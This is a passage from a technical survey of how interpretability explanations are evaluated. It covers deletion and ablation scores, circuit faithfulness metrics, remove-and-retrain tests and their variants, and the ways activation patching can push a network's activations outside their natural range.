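Basu and Chakraborty also compared win rates with raw scores like those in ERASER, this time removing sentences from a model's written reasoning. The two measures disagreed on comprehensiveness in 44% of cases, nearly always because the raw score was favourable and the win rate was not. For one 70-billion-parameter model on a sentiment task, the raw comprehensiveness was 0.86, which looks excellent, but the win rate was 20% because removing most random choices of sentences did just as much damage.

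Such comparisons are fair only if each explanation removes the same amount. Some recent tests keep each word with a probability equal to its attribution. If one method scores two words 0.8 and 0.2 and another scores them 0.4 and 0.1, the methods agree on the ranking, but the first keeps twice as many words on average. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, correct this by raising each method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average probability of keeping a word equals a set value $\pi$:

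$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

where $m$ is now the number of words and $s_i$ is the attribution of word $i$. With this correction, no method was best throughout on the sufficiency version of the test.

### How ablation choices change a circuit's score

In 2024, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found that circuit scores are just as sensitive to how the test is set up. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* lists six choices involved in testing a circuit, including the replacement value, the token positions to ablate and whether to ablate whole components or single connections between them. It compares seven earlier studies, no two of which made all the same choices. They then repeated the faithfulness test of the IOI circuit with different settings.

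| Change to the original test | Effect on the faithfulness score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Resample instead of using means | Lower |
| Ablate outside heads only, but at every token position | Lower |
| Use more sentences to compute the means | Higher |
| Average the percentages for single sentences | Much higher |

The original circuit specified token positions as well as heads, but the test in the third row ablates at every position.

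Some combinations gave scores above 100%, meaning that the circuit alone put the right name further ahead of the wrong one than the full model did, while others gave scores below 0%, meaning that it put the wrong name ahead. The version that best matched the original hypothesis, with single connections at specified positions, had a median score well over 100%. Miller and colleagues argue that researchers who had started with another test might have settled on a different circuit.

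The order of averaging matters because the score is a ratio. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the full model's gives 85%, but averaging the percentages for each sentence, 75% and 500%, gives 288%. In the IOI data, some sentences had scores in the tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model's logit difference was close to zero. A circuit can therefore have a good average score and still fail on many individual sentences.

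Part of the disagreement arises because different kinds of ablation define different correct circuits, not because of noise or strange activations. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer, compiled from written code, that computes what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Resampling leaves that information intact, so the connection can be left out of the circuit, but replacing it with zeros destroys the information, so the connection must be included. Three search algorithms had seemed to miss part of the correct circuit. When the researchers used the same kind of ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it, all three recovered it perfectly.

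Miller and colleagues conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task". For IOI, replacing activations with zeros rather than means requires the circuit to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all. As in the linear example, the two tests give different results because they use different reference points.

### Passing the test without being specific

A circuit can pass a removal test for reasons unrelated to its task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* examines this in five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, an automated method called EAP-IG, which approximates activation patching, selected the top 10% of attention heads and MLP layers. The task's circuit consisted of the components selected in at least half of the examples. The paper then zeroed each circuit, zeroed a random set with the same number of heads and MLP layers,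 and compared the damage:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the random set} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

Average necessity across six tasks was 0.56, so the circuits mattered more than random components. They were also consistent, with about 89% of the components selected for a typical example belonging to the task's circuit. But ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own. The difference, which the paper calls the *specificity gap*, averaged 0.7 percentage points.

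The circuits for different tasks shared most of their components. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of these were MLP layers. Deleting layers that the model needs for almost everything will damage performance on any task, so a random set of components is too easy a comparison, and another task's circuit is a harder one.

A second selection method, RelP, gave a slightly larger gap but often chose different components. For the same task, only 23% of the components that either method selected were selected by both. By the same measure, EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%. Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific, but under EAP-IG only about 4% of the neurons selected for a typical example belonged to the task's circuit.

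For its check with mean ablation, the paper took the means from corrupted prompts for the task.

| Circuit | Necessity, zeros | Necessity, means | Specificity gap, zeros | Specificity gap, means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP layers, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

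The contrast between the two kinds of circuit remained when the ablation changed. For circuits of heads and MLP layers, the drops in accuracy under the two ablations had a correlation of 0.97. The contrast was much more stable than the IOI percentages, perhaps because the same replacement affects both sides of each comparison. Such comparisons aren't always stable, since the win rates in ICE also came from them and still moved by up to 44 points. The check also covers only two constant replacements, and resampling might give different results.

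### Grading removal by removal

If a researcher finds an explanation by removal and grades it by the same kind of removal, the grade partly measures the explanation's agreement with itself. On a linear model, occlusion with zeros gets the best possible deletion score when the deletion test also uses zeros, whether or not zero is a sensible reference point. A bad replacement value distorts the explanation and the grade in the same way, so the test can't detect the error.

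The circularity is only partial, because occlusion removes one patch at a time while the curves remove more and more patches together. A good score therefore also requires the effects of removing single patches to predict the effect of removing many. Occlusion scored below random on insertion, which shows that an explanation made by removal can still fail a removal test.

A researcher can also search directly for the explanation with the best score. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues that every such measure allows this. The paper uses beam search to optimize comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Beam search builds an explanation in steps and keeps several of the best candidates at each step. The resulting explanations matched or beat LIME's across a range of evaluations.

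Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, optimized the insertion and deletion curves directly. Their method, Ra-NEM, trains a second network to rank the pixels of a photograph. Each training step draws a random number $k$, keeps the top $k$ pixels and replaces the rest with zeros, a blur or noise. It adjusts the second network to raise the probability of the class the classifier gave to the intact photograph. Because every $k$ is equally likely, raising the average probability raises the area under the insertion curve.

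Møller and colleagues graded the rankings by the insertion score minus the deletion score, on 1,000 photographs not used in training. Ra-NEM, which was trained for this test, averaged 0.494 across four classifiers, compared with 0.422 for RISE. It came first on three of them but fifth on VGG16, where RISE scored 0.139 higher. Møller and colleagues suggest this is because Ra-NEM predicts a ranking in one pass, while most of the other methods work directly on the classifier's output for each photograph.

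The researchers accept that scores depend on what replaces the deleted pixels, but argue that Ra-NEM's lead does not. On the ConvNeXt classifier, it beat RISE by 0.429 to 0.266 with noise, by 0.466 to 0.267 with zeros and by 0.261 to 0.198 with blurring. However, Ra-NEM was trained on all three replacements, which weakens this evidence. Its rankings also changed little when the researchers slightly altered the photographs, and a great deal when they randomized the classifier's weights. A ranking that ignored the classifier would fail the randomization check, but a ranking can pass both checks and still put the wrong pixels first.

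*Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* trains the classifier itself so that its explanations score better on insertion and deletion tests. The scores can then improve because the network has changed, even if the explanation method is no better.

Optimizing the score is legitimate when someone wants to know the effect of removal itself. An engineer who shrinks a language model by deleting attention heads will run it with those heads at zero. The best set to delete does the least damage at zero, whether or not zero is a natural activation. The same applies to factory staff who need to know which part of a camera's view they can cover with a black panel. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* accordingly recommends its optimized explanations for practical use.

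A doctor who asks whether a network based its diagnosis on the tumour wants to know about the intact scan, and no part of the scan will be covered when the network is in use. A high deletion score is therefore weak evidence for an explanation if the test uses the same removal method that produced it. Testing the same explanation with a different removal method is more informative, especially if the explanation also scores higher than random regions of the same size.

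## Does retraining after removal solve the off-distribution problem?

A deletion test runs a network on altered pictures that its training never prepared it for. One remedy is to train a new network on pictures altered in the same way. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, built a test of attribution methods on this idea and called it *remove and retrain* (ROAR):

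1. Train a network, then use an attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels, between 10% and 90%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network of the same design from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure the new network's accuracy on the altered test images. The lower it is, the better the attribution method.

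Hooker and colleagues applied retraining after removal to ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird photographs) and Food 101 (food photographs). They made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each.

Retraining restored most of the accuracy lost to random pixel removal. The original ImageNet network classified 76.68% of intact test images correctly, but only 0.5% when the average colour replaced a random 90% of the pixels. Networks retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Lost information can therefore explain at most 13 points of the original network's 76-point fall, and the rest came from the images being unfamiliar.

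### Which methods beat a random ranking?

The methods Hooker and colleagues tested all start from the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as a pixel changes. *Integrated Gradients* adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the photograph. *SmoothGrad* averages the attributions for 15 noisy copies of the photograph. *SmoothGrad-Squared* squares those attributions before averaging them, and *VarGrad* takes their variance. The table shows accuracy (%) after removing 90% of the pixels and retraining, so lower numbers are better.

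| Ranking | Birdsnap | Food 101 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Nothing removed) | 66.7 | 84.5 | 76.7 |
| Random | 38.1 | 68.4 | 63.5 |
| Edge detector | 44.3 | 69.6 | 65.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 60.3 | 80.9 | 68.2 |
| The same with SmoothGrad | 64.5 | 82.9 | 69.8 |
| The same with SmoothGrad-Squared | 14.9 | 27.8 | 29.4 |
| The same with VarGrad | 16.4 | 25.2 | 25.3 |

Integrated Gradients did worse than a random ranking of pixels on all three datasets, and adding SmoothGrad made it worse. On the bird photographs, deleting the 90% of pixels that Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad ranked highest lowered accuracy by only two points. At this level of removal, plain gradients and Guided Backprop, a variant that ignores negative signals, also did worse than random. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad clearly did better.

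The sign of the scores partly explains this. A pixel with a strongly negative score also influences the output, but a ranking by signed score puts it last. Squaring the basic scores, without averaging, moved them slightly ahead of a random ranking. Hooker and colleagues could not explain the much larger gains from SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, but they noticed that both tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered across the picture.

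### The retrained network is a different network

ROAR tests a retrained network, which is different from the one the attribution method explained. Hooker and colleagues accept this, but argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the original network very probably used the removed pixels too. If accuracy does not fall, either the pixels were useless or other pixels carry the same information.

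The second possibility can make a correct ranking look no better than a wrong one. Suppose two features each predict the right answer perfectly, and a network uses only the first. The correct ranking puts the first feature on top, but when that feature is removed, a new network learns to use the second and still gets every answer right. The opposite ranking gets the same score, and accuracy falls only when both features are removed. Hooker and colleagues suggest testing several levels of removal to catch such sudden falls. That would reveal that the features are redundant, but not which one the original network used.

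Their own test on artificial data shows how far a network's needs can differ from those of its replacement. Each example has 16 features,

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\,\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}$$

and the label is whether $z$ is positive. Only the first four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are non-zero, so only four features carry information about $z$. The noise $\eta$ is common to all the features, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is separate noise. Hooker and colleagues took the worst possible ranking, with the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, the accuracy of a linear model fell quickly as those features disappeared, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 were gone. They conclude that only ROAR identified the bad ranking.

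The formula allows another interpretation, in which the original model did use the 12 features. They contain no information about $z$, but they do contain information about $\eta$, so a least-squares model gives them weight to help subtract that noise from the four informative features. The original model's accuracy fell because it lost inputs it was using. The retrained model could do without them by cancelling $\eta$ within the four informative features. ROAR correctly measured which features the task requires, but the original model also relied on others.

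### Information in the shape of the hole

The retrained network can also learn from the removal itself. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of deciding whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution method highlights the object, so ROAR covers it with a flat patch. The retrained network can then tell which side the object was on from the position of the patch. Its accuracy stays high, so the good explanation gets a bad score.

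Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that marks the removed pixels, and $x'$ the altered image. Rong and colleagues split the information that the altered image carries about the class into three terms:

$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The first term on the right, the quantity of interest, is the information in the pixel values once the mask is known. The second is the information in the mask alone. The third can offset the second, but only if the altered image leaves some doubt about which pixels are missing. Filling them with a flat colour leaves almost no doubt, so the third term is close to zero and offsets almost none of the information leaked by the mask.

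The leak can be large. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, without pixel values. The network reached almost 80% accuracy on masks from Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

Their alternative, *remove and debias* (ROAD), makes the removed pixels hard to detect. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours (1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one) and adds a little noise. If neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves for all the missing values together.

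A consistent test should rank methods similarly whether it removes the most important pixels first or the least important. When removed pixels were filled with a flat colour, the rankings of eight methods under the two orders had a correlation of −0.01. With interpolation, the correlation rose to 0.61. Among four versions of Integrated Gradients, the one with SmoothGrad ranked worst under the flat colour when the most important pixels were removed first, but best when the least important were. With interpolation, it ranked best in both orders. SmoothGrad's poor results in ROAR may therefore be partly due to leaking masks, although Hooker and colleagues used different photographs.

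Interpolation also made retraining nearly unnecessary. Rankings with and without retraining had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders, up from 0.15 and 0.09 with a flat colour. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which cuts computing time by about 99% and means that the test uses the network that the attributions describe. However, *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that ROAD, unlike ROAR, is limited to vision because interpolation relies on properties of images.

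### Better scores from less information

A leaking mask makes a good explanation look bad. ROAR can also make an uninformative explanation look good. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, start from the *data processing inequality*, a theorem stating that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. If $A$ is an attribution map for an input $X$, $Z$ stands for the model and the attribution method, and $\tilde{A}$ is a version of the map processed without looking at the model or the data, then

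$$I(Z; \tilde{A} \mid X) \le I(Z; A \mid X)$$

Blurring a map, for example, cannot make it more informative about the model. But its ROAR score can improve.

They prove this with an input of two independent random bits, where the right answer is always the first bit. Half the attribution maps rank the first bit higher, and half the second. ROAR removes the top-ranked bit, which leaves the answer in place in half the cases, so a retrained model can be right 75% of the time on average. Replacing every map with one that always ranks the first bit higher lowers accuracy to 50%, the best possible ROAR score, even though the new map carries no information about the model.

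The example gives reason to doubt that a fall in accuracy means the original model used what was removed. If the maps that favour the second bit describe models that mistakenly use it, those maps are faithful and the replacement is wrong about those models. The replacement still scores better because it finds the bit that matters for the task.

In photographs, the shape of the removed region has a similar effect. Song and colleagues compared removing random single pixels with removing one random rectangle from images in CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. Neither method used any information about a network.

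| Share removed | Accuracy, random pixels | Accuracy, one random block |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Removing a single pixel leaves neighbours that carry much of the same information, but removing a large block deletes those neighbours too. An attribution map with large connected patches can therefore beat random pixels by a wide margin without identifying anything the network used. This casts doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, the methods that removed whole objects. A fairer test would compare each method with random regions of the same shapes as those it selects.

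Song and colleagues then blurred real attribution maps with a Gaussian filter before running ROAR. Across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three levels of removal, blurring improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Replacing each value in the map with the largest value nearby, which also makes patches more connected, improved it in 74. Some of the improvements were small. But the smoothness of the maps, measured by how much neighbouring values differ, accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy across unblurred methods at a given level of removal.

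The inequality alone does not prove that these improvements are spurious. Removing the grain from a photograph adds no information about the scene but can make it easier to recognize, and blurring might likewise improve a noisy map's ranking of the pixels. Comparing random pixels with random blocks gives stronger evidence of a bias, because neither contains any information about a network for smoothing to bring out.

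This bias remains in ROAD, which fills in the removed pixels differently but still takes the shape of the removed region from the attribution map. Blurring the maps improved ROAD scores in 78 of 81 comparisons. Interpolation may even favour connected patches, because it can restore an isolated pixel from its neighbours much better than the middle of a large region. However, Song and colleagues retrained the networks in these tests, whereas ROAD as Rong and colleagues proposed it does not use retraining. Song and colleagues advise researchers to report the smoothness of each method's maps beside its score and not to rank methods by ROAR alone.

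### Training on removal before explaining

Another approach is to train the network that people will actually use on inputs with features removed. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue for this in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They see a different problem with unfamiliar inputs than Hooker and colleagues, who had objected that, without retraining, nobody can tell whether accuracy fell because information was lost or because the input was unfamiliar. Hase and colleagues reply that for one trained network there is no ambiguity, because replacing the features changed the prediction, and a network trained on such altered inputs would be a different network.

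Their own objection is that a network's response to an unfamiliar input depends on things other than what it learned from the data, including its random starting weights. Suppose someone trains a language model to classify single words as positive or negative, then explains it by replacing the word with a marker for missing text. Every removal leaves only the marker, which never occurred alone in that training, so every attribution is a comparison with the same arbitrary output. Two networks that learned the same thing about "terrible" from the same data could give the word different attribution scores because their random starting weights differed.

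People expect an explanation to reflect how the model learned to interpret features as evidence. Hase and colleagues call an explanation *socially misaligned* if it reflects something else. By this standard, an attribution can correctly measure the effect of removing a word and still mislead readers.

The proposed remedy, *Counterfactual Training*, pairs every training text with a copy that has the same label but keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. In tests with BERT, an early language model that people adapt to classification, this lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets but raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points. Before this training, some ways of replacing removed words did more than ten points worse than others, but afterwards the differences almost disappeared.

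Explanations often scored worse on the model trained with missing words. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages of text, researchers searched for the words whose removal lowered the model's confidence most. Removing them lowered confidence by 72.8 points in the ordinary model and 47.8 points in the one trained with missing words. Hase and colleagues infer that high scores are easier to obtain when the altered texts are unfamiliar, because a search can find sets of words that push the model's confidence to an extreme. This is plausible, but the second model was also trained to answer from incomplete texts, so deleting words should lower its confidence less even if the altered texts were equally familiar to both models.

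Training on removal can change which features the network uses. If two features always match, an ordinary network may read only the second. If training sometimes hides the second, the network has to learn to read the first as well. With a standard loss and plenty of data, its best response to a partial input is the probability of each class given the remaining features. Conditional replacement is meant to compute the same probabilities, but here the network produces them itself. An explanation should credit both features because the network uses both. The explanation can be faithful, provided that people use this network and not the ordinary one.

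*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) recommends much the same training for RoBERTa, which had already been pretrained to fill in masked words. Performance did not fall on any of 16 datasets, possibly because of that pretraining, and a statistical test supported the claim that masked inputs were no longer off-distribution.

### Fine-tuning a copy for the test

Someone explaining an existing network cannot change how its developers trained it. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) therefore fine-tune a copy of the network on inputs with random parts removed, and use the copy to grade explanations. Because the removal is random, it carries no information about the class or the attribution methods under test. The same copy can be used for every method, whereas ROAR needs new networks for each.

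The test must then stay within what the copy has practised. If fine-tuning removed at most a share $\beta$ of the $n$ features, and an explanation highlights $s$ of them, F-Fidelity deletes a random fraction of those $s$, equal to

$$\alpha = \min\left(\alpha_0, \frac{\beta n}{s}\right)$$

where $\alpha_0$ is the fraction that the experimenter would otherwise choose. Suppose an image has 1,000 patches, fine-tuning removed up to 100 of them, and the explanation highlights 400. Deleting half the explanation would remove 200 patches, so the test deletes only a quarter of it.

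Zheng and colleagues checked this by adding increasing amounts of random noise to the maps from a reasonably good attribution method. A sound test should rank the maps by how much noise they contain. The table gives the correlation between this correct ranking and the one produced by deleting important pixels, with the signs arranged so that 1 means perfect agreement and −1 means complete reversal. Grad-CAM produces coarse, smooth maps, and CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are sets of small photographs.

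| Test | CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain deletion | 0.68 | −0.81 | 0.97 |
| ROAR | 0.66 | −0.99 | −0.63 |
| Random partial deletion, no fine-tuning | 1.00 | −0.20 | 1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

On CIFAR-100, ROAR ranked the Grad-CAM maps in almost exactly the reverse of the correct order, giving the noisiest the best score. Deleting only part of each explanation did as well as F-Fidelity in two of the three columns, which means much of the improvement came from gentler deletion rather than fine-tuning. On short film reviews, plain deletion was already nearly perfect.

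Noise should also break up a smooth map, so a test that merely gave higher scores to connected patches could pass this check. Such a bias would have helped ROAR here, which makes its reversal interesting. Either the bias is weaker for Grad-CAM, where Song and colleagues also found no clear effect of blurring, or another fault, such as information leaking through the mask, outweighed it.

A fine-tuned copy is presumably closer to the original than a network trained from scratch, but it is still a separate network. Hase and colleagues make this objection to an earlier method that used a special model for evaluation. If fine-tuning makes the copy use a feature that the original did not use, explanations will be graded on how well they describe the copy rather than the original.

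### Preparing a network for ablation

ROAR has no useful counterpart for internal components. If someone retrained GPT-2 small without head L9H9, the new network would divide the work among the other 143 heads differently. Its accuracy would show whether a network of that design needs one more head, not what L9H9 did in the original. It is more promising to ablate components during the original training, so that the network learns to handle their absence. Li and Janson trace part of the harm from ablation to abnormal activations that the network was never trained to regulate, which suggests that such training could reduce the harm.

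Dropout already does some of this, because it regularly sets activations to zero during training. But standard dropout zeroes each number independently, while ablating a head zeroes 64 numbers together. If each had a 10% chance of being zero, all 64 would be zero at once with probability $10^{-64}$. To bring head ablation within the training distribution, a developer would have to drop whole heads during training.

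This could also make the network harder to interpret, since it would encourage the kind of backup that Redwood Research warned about. The ablation would be on-distribution, but we would learn less from the experiment about how the network usually works.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, leave the network as it is and train its division into components. Their method, VPD, splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces, plus a small remainder:

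$$W \approx \sum_c \mathbf{u}_c \mathbf{v}_c^{\top}$$

Each piece responds to one direction in the incoming activations and writes to one direction in the output. For every token, a second network gives each piece an importance $g$ between 0 and 1. VPD multiplies the piece by a number $m$ between $g$ and 1, so a piece with importance 1 stays whole and one with importance 0 can be partly or entirely removed. Training adjusts the pieces and their importances to keep the model's predictions close to the original ones whatever values $m$ takes, while using as few important pieces as possible.

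Requiring this for every combination is much stricter than requiring it only when all the unimportant pieces are deleted at once. Two pieces may cancel each other, so deleting both changes nothing but deleting only one does damage. VPD has to count both as important. The stricter rule also excludes a trivial solution with one piece for each training text, designed to reproduce the model's output on that text alone. That solution would pass if the test always deleted all the other pieces, but it should fail when some of them stay in place and interfere.

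Since nobody can try every combination, VPD samples some at random and uses gradient ascent to search for especially harmful ones. Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The method produced about 10,000 active pieces, an average of 205 of which were important for a given token. Under random partial ablations of the unimportant pieces, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84, roughly what it was 27% of the way through the model's original training.

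A search can still find harmful combinations. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25.3 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this but have not settled how much is enough. They do not want complete robustness, because a thorough search can combine tiny stray effects from parts of the network that are not useful for that text.

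VPD also still has a replacement value, since deleting a piece sets its weights to zero, but its training selects pieces for which this does little harm when they are unimportant. Training doesn't do the same for important pieces, because VPD always leaves a piece with importance 1 in place. Deleting an important piece to see what it does can therefore still put the model in a state that neither its own training nor VPD's has made safe to interpret.

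## Does the altered network still use its normal mechanism?

An intervention can mislead a researcher even when it produces the predicted output. Suppose a researcher thinks that one direction in a language model's activations records whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. The researcher runs the model on "The keys near the cabinet", overwrites that direction with its value from "The key near the cabinet", and sees the model switch from "are" to "is". This fits the hypothesis, but the model may have reached "is" through neurons that never become active on any ordinary sentence. The researcher would then have learned how to control the model, but not how it normally tells singular from plural. Attributions based on removing parts of the input can mislead for a similar reason, because a model can behave differently on perturbed inputs than on real ones.

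### Patches that leave the natural set

Activation patching looks safe in this respect, since it copies only values that the network really produced. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, showed why that is not enough. Take a component whose activation is just two numbers, and suppose that its natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$. Measured from the centre, one input gives the point $(r, 0)$ and another gives $(0, r)$, both on the edge of the disc. A patch that takes the first coordinate from one and the second from the other produces $(r, r)$, at a distance of

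$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2}$$

from the centre. This is about 41% further out than any natural activation.

If the natural activations in this example are spread evenly over the disc, only about 9% of randomly chosen pairs give a patched point outside it. But Grant and colleagues proved that every convex shape (one without dents or holes) has some pairs that give a point outside it, unless the shape is a box with sides parallel to the axes. If every mixture of coordinates stayed inside the shape, an experimenter could build any combination of the allowed values by swapping in one coordinate at a time, so the shape would contain every combination and would therefore be a box. The activations of two neurons that always rise and fall together do not fill such a box, because they leave two of its corners empty.

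They then measured how far three common methods move activations. *Mean-difference patching* adds the average difference between two groups of activations, such as those for singular and plural subjects, to move an activation from one group towards the other. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rebuilds each activation from a few active units, which researchers hope they can interpret. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) uses gradient descent to find one or more directions along which swapping values between two inputs changes the output as a hypothesis predicts.

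For each method, Grant and colleagues computed how far, on average, the altered activations would have to be moved to match the natural ones. They tested the first two methods on Llama-3-8B and DAS on a Llama-based model of similar size. All three methods produced activations further from the natural ones than one natural sample was from another. This shows that the activations are unusual, but not that the conclusions drawn from them are wrong.

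### Harmless and pernicious divergence

An altered activation is *divergent* if it lies outside the natural set. The divergence is *harmless* if it does not affect later computation. For example, if the next layer's output depends only on the sum of two numbers, raising one by 5 and lowering the other by 5 may create a pair that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same. In general, adding a vector $v$ is harmless to a layer with weights $W$ if $Wv = 0$. Changing a number is also harmless if later layers depend only on its sign and the sign stays the same.

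Divergence is *pernicious* if it activates a *hidden pathway*, meaning a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural activations but affects the output after an intervention. Grant and colleagues give an example with three units that read four numbers, where ReLU turns negative values into zero:

$$
\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= \text{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)\\
u_2 &= \text{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5)\\
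u_3 &= \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)
\end{aligned}
$$

The network outputs "A" if the three units add up to more than zero, and "B" otherwise. Each class has two natural activations. The average for A minus the average for B is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, so mean-difference patching adds this vector to each B activation.

| Activation | $(h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4)$ | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
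| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, case 1, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, case 2, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The patch changes the answer to "A" in both cases. In case 2 it does so through $u_1$, which also produces "A" for one of the four natural activations, but in case 1 it does so only through $u_3$, which is zero on all four. An experimenter who looked only at the answers would count both cases as successes.

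A hidden pathway can also change behaviour that the experiment doesn't test. In an extended version of the example, $u_3$ and a signal from the context also feed a third answer, "C". The patched network still answers "A" when that signal is weak, but at a strength of 0.8 it answers "C", which no natural activation would produce at that strength. Grant and colleagues call this a *dormant behavioural change*. Ruling it out would mean testing the patch in every possible context.

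Whether divergence is a problem depends on what the researcher wants to claim. A researcher who wants a reliable way to make the network answer "A" may not care which unit produces the answer. But only case 2 could be evidence that the network normally distinguishes A from B along this direction.

### The subspace illusion

Patching along a single direction can activate a hidden pathway in a particularly deceptive way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input. It turns a number $x$ into three hidden values and combines them:

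$$(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x), \qquad \text{output} = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x$$

The signal travels through $h_3$. $h_1$ also varies with the input, but it is *disconnected*, meaning that the output does not depend on it. Changing $h_2$ could change the output, but $h_2$ is *dormant*, meaning that it is zero for every input.

Neither $h_1$ nor $h_2$ has any effect when patched alone. But suppose the experimenter patches along the direction halfway between them, $\mathbf{v} = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, copying from an input of 5 into a run on an input of 1. The hidden values are $(5, 0, 5)$ for the first input and $(1, 0, 1)$ for the second, and the patch moves the second set by

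$$\big(\mathbf{v} \cdot (5,0,5) - \mathbf{v} \cdot (1,0,1)\big)\,\mathbf{v} = \frac{4}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{(1,1,0)}{\sqrt{2}} = (2, 2, 0)$$

This gives $(3, 2, 1)$, so the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, as it would be if the direction carried the input. The disconnected value differed between the two inputs, and the patch transferred that difference to the dormant value, which changed the output.

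The MLP layers of a transformer have plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 small, each computes 3,072 hidden values and compresses them into 768 numbers for the residual stream, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS on the IOI task to look for a direction that records which of the two names comes first. They searched the MLP in layer 8, which lies between the heads that send this information and those that use it, although Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from that MLP. They also searched the residual stream after layer 8.

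The table shows how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A score of 100% means that the preference disappeared on average, and a higher score means that it reversed.

| What the experimenter patches | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
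| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

For the MLP, the ignored part of the direction is the component that the layer's output weights cannot pass on, and most of the effect depended on it. Patching the entire layer, which includes that direction, slightly strengthened the right answer. For the residual stream, the ignored part is the component that does not affect where the name movers attend, and leaving it out made little difference.

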